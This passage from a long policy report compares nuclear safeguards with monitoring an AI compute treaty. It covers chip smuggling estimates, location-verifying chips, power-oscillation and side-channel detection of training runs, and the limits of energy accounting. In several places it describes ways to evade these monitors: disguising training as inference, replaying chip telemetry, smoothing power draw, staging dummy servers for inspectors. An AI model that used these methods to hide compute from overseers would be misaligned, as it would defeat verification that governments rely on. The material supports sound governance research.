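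| Maraging steel, a very strong alloy | Rotors of later machines, and flexible joints between rotor sections | Aerospace firms, toolmakers |
| Flow-forming machines | Rolling metal into thin, seamless tubes | Makers of car wheels |
| Balancing machines | Finding small weight errors that would shake a rotor apart | Turbine and engine makers |
| Electron-beam welders | Joining parts without warping them | Aircraft engine makers |
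| Vacuum pumps | Removing the air that would slow the rotor | Laboratories, chip factories |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | Cutting parts to fine tolerances | Most precision manufacturers |

Many of these items came from Germany and Switzerland, and the suppliers apparently trained Iranians to use the critical equipment. One such purchase means little, but a firm that buys all seven and sells no product that needs them is a strong lead.

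Monitors have also read too much into a single item. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuge rotors, and the US government cited them in its case for invading Iraq. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that the tubes were for artillery rockets.

Iraq's earlier purchases had been a better guide. During the 1980s its agents left a buying trail in Europe that led intelligence analysts to suspect a centrifuge program. Analysts learned the program's scale, including a plan to run a cascade of 500 centrifuges by 1996, only after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN and IAEA inspectors could enter the country. The inspectors found blueprints marked as the property of Uranit, the German partner in the European enrichment company Urenco. At least two experts from the German firm MAN had helped Iraq with the designs.

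### What the Khan network sold

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch laboratory that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. He gained access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974 and left for Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan sent purchasing agents to its embassies to buy what it could not make. Western intelligence agencies estimated that before 1992 Pakistan could produce 9,000 to 15,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, enough for two or three bombs.

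Khan then sold enrichment technology to other countries. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Pakistan confirmed at the end of 2003, after months of denials, that he had passed it to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran got its first blueprints through a foreign intermediary around 1987 and eventually acquired about 2,000 components and some subassemblies. North Korea reportedly received designs, a few assembled centrifuges, some UF6 and a "shopping list" of equipment for making thousands more machines.

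Libya bought the most complete package. In 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges, the first Pakistani type, and most of the parts for another 200. In 2000 it imported two of the more advanced P-2 machines and some small cylinders of UF6, and ordered 10,000 more P-2s. Parts for them began arriving in December 2002. Habib assumed that a P-2 produces 5 SWU a year, so 10,000 would produce 50,000 SWU a year, enough for about ten bombs.

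American and British intelligence services uncovered the program before it could make any. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where searchers found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programs that December. When IAEA inspectors examined the equipment in January 2004, they found it in unopened boxes.

Satellites and air samplers could not have found this program, because none of the P-2 centrifuges had run. However, the Khan network had by then been supplying customers for about 16 years. It was easier to find because it supplied several countries, and a breakthrough in one case led to the others.

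Second-hand equipment can also mislead inspectors. The IAEA found traces of HEU on some of Libya's P-2 parts and on centrifuges in Iran. An HEU particle on a rotor may come from the previous owner, so it doesn't prove that the buyer has enriched uranium.

A centrifuge program also needs uranium. A report for the Japanese government estimated that North Korea could make 60 kg of HEU, a little over two significant quantities, by running 2,700 centrifuges for three years on 17 tonnes of UF6. That much solid UF6 occupies only about 3.5 cubic meters, so a monitor can't rely on spotting the shipment by its size and has to depend on the supplier's accounts. A state that mines its own uranium doesn't need a supplier, which is one reason Kemp proposed looking for secret conversion plants.

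### Centrifuges that leave no trail

In a later article, Kemp argues that a state may not need a supplier for the centrifuges either, because nearly all states could build the basic 1960s machine without foreign help or any material that export controls could withhold. His evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. If he is right, export controls cannot stop a determined state, and a secret plant would be extremely hard to detect. He concludes that governments may have to go back to addressing the reasons states want the bomb.

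A state could plausibly avoid controlled goods by building simple centrifuges like the earliest ones, but it would have to build more machines and wait longer. The engineer Gernot Zippe, who was brought from a detention camp, developed the basic machine in the Soviet Union after 1946 with a team of German specialists. An early version had a rotor only 25 to 30 cm long. Short rotors stay below the speed at which a spinning tube starts to bend and vibrate, so they don't need the flexible joints that longer rotors do. Early aluminum and steel machines each produced 1 SWU a year or less. A state would need at least 5,000 of them to make enough HEU for one bomb a year, compared with about 1,000 P-2s.

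The Khan network's customers are the main evidence on the other side. Libya told the IAEA that it began its own effort in the early 1980s with a European expert's help and never produced a working centrifuge. Iran started in 1985 and had foreign blueprints within about two years, but it spent most of the following decade trying to get a machine to work. Drawings and parts evidently didn't teach the workshop skill needed to make a rotor that survives. Defenders of export controls can add that a state without foreign help would probably have struggled even more.

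Kemp could answer that these states bought because buying looked quicker, and that they failed because of poor management. The evidence does not settle this. The twenty countries that succeeded are a large share of those that tried, but countries with good engineers are more likely to try, so their success is weak evidence about what nearly every state could do. Kemp's argument is strongest for a state with a competent machine-tool industry.

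The dispute affects how much a monitor can infer from finding no suspicious purchases. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret enrichment plant, and that watching purchases would reveal 80% of such plants. Finding no suspicious purchases should lower the estimate to about 2%. If half of all secret plants could be built without controlled goods, the same finding should lower it only to about 6%.

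### Why nobody builds AI chips in secret

Most states could not come close to making a frontier AI chip alone, because production depends on ASML's lithography machines, TSMC's factories and three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Even in packaging, Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC at a similar scale or yield (the share of chips that work). A government that could monitor these few companies would know about nearly every new frontier chip.

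Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that the parties to a treaty could track each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. If monitoring failed, the parties could halt production, since only a handful of plants are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and political obstacles.

A chip factory is much harder to hide than a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can secretly build one for frontier chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. A data center's owner can buy finished chips from a reseller and plug them in. A factory's owner would have to obtain lithography machines from a company that knows all its customers, then depend on that company for years to keep them working. Companies like ASML send their own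 staff to maintain these machines, and a US bill called the Match Act would make them get American permission to service restricted ones, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

If a treaty lowered its limit on computing power, simpler chips would be enough to exceed it, and a covert chip factory would become more feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data center that used its chips, so a monitor would lose track of the data centers first.

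Monitoring TSMC would not cover China's own production, however. The Chinese chip designer Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reports that Huawei has obtained chips from both the Chinese foundry SMIC and TSMC, which came under investigation for making them. China would not need a secret factory if it could understate the output of a known one, much as a country might divert uranium from a declared enrichment plant. Checking for this would require inspectors inside the factory.

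### How many chips cross a closed border

American export controls on AI chips are a test of how well a buying trail works. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since October 2022. Large numbers of these chips have still reached China, even though the supply chain is highly concentrated and the main seller is one American company.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. Epoch based the estimate on two counts, one of chips leaving legal channels and one of chips going on sale in China.

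For the first count, Epoch compiled twelve cases from indictments and press investigations. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the total. One involves servers made by Super Micro, an American company, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. On the other hand, some smuggling never comes to light. The calculation is roughly

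smuggled total = alleged quantity × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that comes to light. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total is 600,000 at a share of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and about 190,000 at 80%. Epoch's estimate by this method, which allows for doubts about each case, is 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000.

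Epoch assumed that 10% to 80% of smuggled computing power is detected, with a median of 25% (one of its notes gives the upper end as 60%). It based the range partly on tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33% is. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. The analogy is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips, so the model has to assume the probability that a monitor most wants to know.

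For the second count, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so many dealers advertise. Epoch estimated that there were 38 to 150 sellers that year and usually assumed that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added about a fifth to cover buyers who import directly. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

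The two medians are close, but they aren't fully independent, because some press investigations supplied evidence for both. Epoch combined the models by averaging random draws from each, and acknowledges that this makes the range narrower than either model's own and raises the median. The narrower range is reasonable if the two models' errors are unrelated, but if both are wrong in the same direction, the true figure could easily lie outside it.

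Earlier estimates are similar, though partly because they share a method. Grunewald and Fist, whose model Epoch adapted for its second count, gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their figure to 2025 and got a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

Grunewald and Fist also looked for sellers themselves and found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, a figure Grunewald and Fist call patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers told reporters that they worked with several distributors, used shell companies abroad and labeled shipments as tea or toys. Delivery took weeks. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, had six officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly two Mandarin speakers on its staff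 in 2024.

The law gives chip companies little reason to check their customers more carefully. A company faces criminal charges only if it breaks the rules willfully, so one that investigates may learn things that expose it to more legal risk. Grunewald and Fist recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the fines, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does.

### Contracts, dummy servers and a missing 50,000 chips

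Some of the buying trail is in China's public records. In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed contracts from Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. It found purchases of at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million. The chips were often part of large orders for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no license to sell Nvidia products. One state research institute bought four A100 chips for a "communications management platform." Yang (2026) reported in November on similar purchases in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

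Fifty-six chips amount to less than 0.01% of Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power. The contracts show that restricted chips are available enough for a university to buy them through an ordinary tender. They provide almost no evidence about large clusters, because a government hiding one would not publish the contract.

In a much larger case, the US government charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. One of them, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, more than two years before the charges. They also say a front company bought far more servers than it could store or use, a warning sign that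 a monitor could detect by comparing orders with floor space.

In December 2025 a US Commerce Department officer came to check on servers that were supposedly in storage. According to the indictment, Sun helped set up dummy servers for the officer to see, because the real ones had already gone to China.

In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 Nvidia B300 servers and described an Nvidia manager as the central figure. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. Export controls that rely on a supplier's staff to report suspicious customers are weaker if some of the staff are selling to those customers.

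The Megaspeed case is a rare example of someone comparing a company's chip purchases with the chips at its sites. According to Epoch's account of a Bloomberg investigation, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China or may be somewhere Nvidia didn't look, and Epoch says it is possible that none were smuggled.

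The US government moved slowly. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected a site with the Singapore police. The Justice Department later took over, but the joint statement confirming its criminal investigation announced no charges. A Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, and Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

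According to the same statement, 17 people have been charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Such cases show that large-scale smuggling leaves evidence, but they usually reveal less about where the chips are now, which a monitor looking for a secret data center needs to know.

Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting them in data centers abroad. American law has generally allowed this, and Epoch's estimate leaves it out. Since 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule has required licenses for some shipments to foreign data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Companies in the United States can also be a route. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports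 a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned firms in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

### Chips that can report where they are

A chip, unlike a steel tube, can help a monitor locate it. In the strictest proposals, a chip answers a signal from a trusted server, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 200,000 km a second in optical fiber, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of it, and cannot be in China. A cheat can only make the delay longer. The method fails if someone copies the chip's secret key. It also can't locate a chip that stays offline, though the monitor would at least know which chips to ask about.

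The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress has not yet passed it, but Eastland reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include it in the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

Nvidia's trade association had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not comment. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track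 the location of their processors for government audits.

The bill may be weaker than its supporters expect. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March 2026 version lets the Commerce Department choose among about four methods, including "periodic" audits, and gives it up to a year to impose one. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence. The dummy servers support this, since a smuggler who knows the date of a visit has time to prepare.

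The bill also covers only exported chips, so it would help the United States find a smuggled cluster in China but would not help China find a secret one in the United States. A treaty between the two countries would need a system that both could check.

### Weighing plutonium and counting chips

Nuclear inspectors also check stocks against records. At a plant that handles uranium or plutonium in bulk, they calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

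MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Even if no plutonium has been diverted, the measured amount rarely matches the plant's records exactly, because the plutonium is in solutions and powders, some sticks to the pipes, and every measurement has an error. For planning, the IAEA assumes a standard error of about 1% of the plutonium a reprocessing plant processes. For a large commercial plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, that would be about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

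To keep false alarms to 5%, the inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall of less than about 130 kg, which is 1.65 standard errors. With only the annual balance, they would have a 95% chance of noticing a theft only if it reached about 260 kg, enough for over 30 bombs. Inspectors reduce this problem with cameras, seals and more frequent balances. By the same arithmetic, they could detect a missing significant quantity from the annual balance alone at plants that handle less than about 240 kg of plutonium a year.

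Inspectors can count chips, which avoids the measurement error that comes with weighing uranium. Spot checks also work well on countable objects. If a tenth of the servers in a warehouse are dummies, an inspector who picks 30 at random and makes each one run a calculation has a 96% chance of finding at least one dummy.

But nobody keeps a world register of chips. The best public count is Epoch AI's, which Koopmanschap and Barten use to report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have a known owner. These figures must be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total.

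Epoch AI estimated total chip sales, mostly from the chip companies' revenue, and divided them among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and spending figures. It didn't follow individual chips to their owners. For Google's own chips alone, this gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The width of that range is twice Epoch's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China. Plutonium accountants worry about errors of 1%, while the error here is closer to 20%, even though chips are much easier to count.

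Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show which building they are in. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says chip locations are outside the project's scope for now. Concentrated ownership makes the problem smaller, since five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI). A treaty could start by having those five declare where their chips are.

### How many secret clusters the missing chips could fill

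Epoch does not assign 4.5 million H100-equivalents to a named company. About 1.1 million of them belong to Chinese buyers, whom Epoch counts together. The other 3.4 million belong to "other" owners, including smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and firms that buy their own hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million untraced. The table divides each stock by 100,000, the size of a leading data center in mid-2024.

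| Stock at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Clusters of 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smuggled into China, low estimate | 290,000 | 2 |
| Smuggled into China, median | 660,000 | 6 |
| Smuggled into China, high estimate | 1.6 million | 16 |
| Left after further tracing | about 1 million | 10 |
| "Other" owners | 3.4 million | 33 |
| All without a named owner | 4.5 million | 45 |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. Epoch's figure for Chinese buyers excludes smuggled chips. Most of those are probably counted under "other" owners, because they first went to a customer outside China.

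Each number is the most clusters that the stock could fill, and the real number is probably much lower. Smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, who often order 200 or 300 at a time, and the largest single orders in the press reports were for a few thousand. The chips come from several generations, which are awkward to combine in one training run. Many are already serving customers, and most of the "other" owners run their data centers openly. A single hidden cluster could reach a million chips only if one organization controlled the entire unexplained stock.

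The limit applies only to chips with no known owner. A government could build a secret cluster from chips that its own companies bought legally. China's 1.1 million would fill 11 such clusters, and the American companies' stock would fill more than a hundred. Stocks are growing quickly. Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as many H100-equivalents in 2025 as in 2024.

Smuggling the chips for even one 100,000-chip cluster would be a huge operation. The Super Micro scheme, the largest that prosecutors have charged, allegedly involved about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s, and ended in arrests. A training run at the 10^25 FLOP limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose needs only 1,000 H100s for four months, and one Chinese broker told reporters about a single order for 2,400.

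## Training runs and model weights

A monitor who has found a data center and estimated how many chips it holds still cannot tell from the cooling towers whether the chips are training a new model, answering users' questions or simulating the weather. Nor can the monitor tell from the buildings how capable the model inside is, or whose it is, since cloud companies rent chips to other developers.

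Most of the proposed limits apply to training, so a site's legality can depend on whether its chips are training a model or serving users. At their full rated speed, 100,000 H100s would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold of Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposed training ban in about 28 hours. The same chips could serve users for years without breaking that rule. Monthly inspections would probably miss a run that short.

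### The rhythm of a training run

Training does leave one sign outside the building, a regular rise and fall in the power it draws. The chips in an ordinary run stop together after every step to exchange results, so they draw close to full power while computing and much less while waiting. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, reports that an H100's draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds.

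According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), measured power swings repeat at intervals from one second to a few tens of seconds. In the paper's calculation, 100,000 H100s changing power draw in unison would swing by 66.7 MW, or 667 watts each. If the chips varied independently, most of their fluctuations would cancel and the total would vary by about 0.2 MW, because the sum of random fluctuations grows only with the square root of the number of chips. Serving users involves many unrelated requests, so its load is usually much smoother.

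Grid engineers have seen such swings in practice. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*, citing a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, says that a large data center's demand may drop by 300 MW in moments when a training phase ends, then rise again as suddenly. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes large synchronized swings in a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report from a US government laboratory, reproduces recordings of an oscillation that involved a large electricity customer on the Texas grid.

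A sudden drop in power demand is weaker evidence of a training run than a repeating drop. Cuthrell (2026), in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, reports events in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load disappeared within seconds. But large customers, including bitcoin mines, can trip offline when the grid's voltage or frequency fluctuates. ESIG, an association of grid specialists, distinguishes these trips from oscillations caused by the computing work itself.

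The grid operator is well placed to detect the power oscillations of a training run. Chatterjee and colleagues find that phasor measurement units, which operators already use to monitor the grid, work well for oscillations between about 0.1 and 2 cycles per second (Hz). Most training runs oscillate in that range. Faster oscillations need recorders that capture the full electrical waveform and produce far more data. A thermal satellite has almost no chance of detecting the oscillations, because the cooling system smooths out second-by-second changes in heat, and even the 20 passes a day that SatVu hopes to get from a future constellation would be 72 minutes apart. A foreign intelligence service with an instrument elsewhere on the same grid might notice a strong oscillation, since long transmission lines can amplify the slower ones, but it could not tell from this which site was responsible.

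Grid operators want to stop these swings, which can damage generators and cause blackouts. Meta wrote software that fills the pauses with dummy calculations. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the pulses with a performance loss of less than 3%, and that an engineer can turn it on with a single setting. The hardware described in *EasyRider* would spread each drop over tens of seconds. Utilities have also begun to propose limits on oscillations from large customers. A training site with a perfectly steady load may therefore just be following the rules, and the swings that an outside monitor could detect are likely to fade whether or not anyone is hiding.

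### Finding the rhythm with a meter on site

A monitor with a right of entry could put its own meter on the supply cable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested how well this would work. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one in which a single large job, either a training run or a service for users, takes 90% of the load and several small training jobs share the rest. They took the training part from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, who based it on published descriptions because measurements of next-generation data centers were not public.

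The rhythm is harder to find than it sounds because it drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. A test that looked for a strong oscillation at a fixed frequency found 98% of the steady runs, but only 23% of runs whose frequency wandered by 0.4 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues turned to a method from passive sonar, which faces a similar problem with drifting tones. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency in each frame, and searches for the strongest path from frame to frame that does not jump around. The path's score is

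V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L_j(k_j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_{j−1}| ]

N is the number of frames and k_j is the frequency band that the path occupies in frame j. L_j(k_j) is the logarithm of the oscillation's strength in that band, relative to the median for that frame. The second sum penalizes changes in frequency, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A training rhythm changes frequency slowly, so it keeps a high score. Random noise also has peaks, but they appear at unrelated frequencies in successive frames, so the penalty cancels most of the score of a path that connects them.

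With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected 96% to 100% of the simulated training runs, depending on how much they drifted. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A new instrument can do this easily, but a billing meter that records consumption every 15 minutes cannot.

A false alarm rate of 1% per five minutes would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive recordings into one decision per site. They aimed to keep the chance of ever wrongly flagging a site to 0.1%. Three of 2,000 simulated days of innocent activity ended in a false alarm.

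They also simulated eight ways of disguising a run. Only one, which made the amount of work in each step very uneven, seriously weakened the method. Its strongest form let 13% of runs escape detection for a whole day. But in a small real experiment, a model trained this way needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. That model had 30 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than the largest models, so the extra computation needed at full scale could be quite different.

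The meter detects a regular schedule, which some innocent work also follows. Kimpson and colleagues give the examples of servers that only read users' prompts and bulk testing of models. An operator could also install batteries that flatten the load, perhaps to help the grid. The monitor would then have to put its meter between the batteries and the chips. The method does not cover training without synchronized steps.

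### Identifying the work on one chip

A sensor closer to the chip can distinguish more. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, including an idle chip. A program trained on these recordings sorted new ones into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

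The most recognizable part of training is the weight update. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's current dips briefly in a characteristic way. Inference does not update the weights and does not produce this dip.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The program still detected three of them at least 99% of the time, although it had never encountered the disguise being tested. It detected the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, and adding a rule that looks for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator would lose speed even if the disguise failed.

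Chips already report their power use, temperature and activity, so a monitor would not need to install probes. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used more than 1,400 labeled records of such readings to build a program that recognizes training. Gargiulo and Kulp report that it was right about 98% of the time on average, but only 43% of the time on the disguise that was hardest to detect. The more serious weakness is that the operator's own software reports the readings, so an operator could replay old readings from innocent work while the chips do something else.

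Both studies taught a program to recognize training, so it may miss disguises its designers did not anticipate. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only the work that an operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different. His monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, some only five seconds long, and typically raised the alarm after three seconds. It had one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

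With only one false alarm observed, the true rate could be anything from about one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. But at one per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A monitor would have to ignore alarms from single chips and respond only when many chips triggered alarms together, as they would during a large training run.

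Kimpson also found that the check can fail unnoticed. He sets the alarm threshold from a reference recording of declared work, at the level that the most unusual 5% of it exceeds. When he added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of reference recording, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely. The monitor raised no extra alarms on honest work, so inspectors would have had no sign of the problem. They would need to be sure what the chips were doing during the reference recording.

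All this evidence depends on training and inference continuing to look different. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may converge. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practices tasks and learns from the results, the chips already spend much of their time running the model, as they do in inference. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model, without further training, by letting it compute for longer.

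### How much work a meter can miss

A site may be allowed to do some training or a great deal of inference, so a monitor also needs to know whether the chips did more than the operator declared. Every operation uses energy, so a monitor could compare the site's electricity use with the declared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that this comparison is a surprisingly weak check.

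The energy cost of an operation is not fixed. It depends on the precision of the numbers, where in memory they are and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. The monitor has to accept any total that honest work could explain. This leaves room for

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + ΔE] ÷ r_hidden

where r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden one, and ΔE is the uncertainty about the energy that goes into overheads such as fans. If declared operations could cost between 1 and 1.5 units of energy and hidden ones cost 1, the operator could hide half as much work as it declared, even with no uncertainty about overheads. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

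Using measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, one analysis found that a power meter alone might miss hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule constructed for the analysis hid at least 41%. If the monitor can re-run the declared work under known conditions, and the operator accepts every other restriction considered in the analysis, the limit falls to 5.9%.

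If the 5.9% also holds for H100s, a declared site with 10,000 of them could hide the work of 590 chips, which would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in four months. That is below the threshold of Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban and six times the threshold of Scher and colleagues'.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, while the developer keeps records of the training run. Inspectors could later re-run short stretches of the training and check that the results match the snapshots. This could show which model the chips were training and how much computation went into it, which a power meter could not.

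In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed ways to check declared AI work without trusting the chips. Devices vetted by both sides could be placed on the network cables between the chips to intercept the data they exchange. A separate cluster, which both sides can guard, could also re-run part of the declared work, while power meters check that the declared work accounts for the total power used. They outline a plausible answer to each problem they identified, but warn that an operator could probably get around the technical checks until much more research is done.

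Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives a more specific design. Devices on the network cables take all passing data and compute hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The monitor receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and must produce randomly chosen pieces of it on demand in a sealed room without outside connections, where computers re-run the work and report only whether it was permitted. If the operator rewrote the data later, the hashes would no longer match.

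Spot checks work on records as they do on servers in a warehouse. If one record in 1,000 describes forbidden work, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one such record. Cankaya expects such a system to check millions of pieces of work a day. Even if hardware faults caused only one honest re-run in a million to fail, inspectors would have several mismatches to explain each day. Cankaya regards this as a serious danger to an agreement, because a cheat could blame a real mismatch on a malfunction, and a monitor that treated every mismatch as cheating would soon wreck the treaty.

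He also argues that telling training from inference is not enough to monitor many of the rules states might want, such as a rule that a model must pass safety tests before anyone uses it. For those, the monitor has to know which model ran. Inspectors could also test the model's capabilities in the sealed room without taking the weights away.

| Check | What it could establish | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
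| Meter on the site's power supply | Whether a large synchronized training run is under way | Simulation by Kimpson and colleagues |
| The chip's own readings | Whether the chip is training | Measurements by Rahman and Tajdari, but the operator controls the readings |
| Current probe on the chip's cables | Whether the chip is training, or doing undeclared work | Measurements by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson, on H200s at the same hosting company |
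| Energy accounting | How much work the operator could be hiding | Calculation by Kimpson and colleagues from measurements on A100s |
| Network taps and re-running | Which model ran, and for what | Designs by Baker and colleagues and Cankaya |

No row describes a test on a working data center. All of the checks also require site access, so an intelligence service without a treaty could not use them.

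### Copying weights

The finished weights are the counterpart of fissile material, since the chips, the building and the power supply exist to produce them. The size of the file is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits), which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Sending it would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and ten seconds at 800 gigabits per second, the speed of a single chip's link to its neighbors in Meta's cluster.

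A state that wants 100 copies of a model has to train it only once, because copying the weights produces an identical model and leaves the original intact. To make 100 bombs with 8 kg of plutonium in each, a state has to produce 800 kg, which would take almost four years at the 4 kg a week that the Karlsruhe plant was separating in the 1980s.

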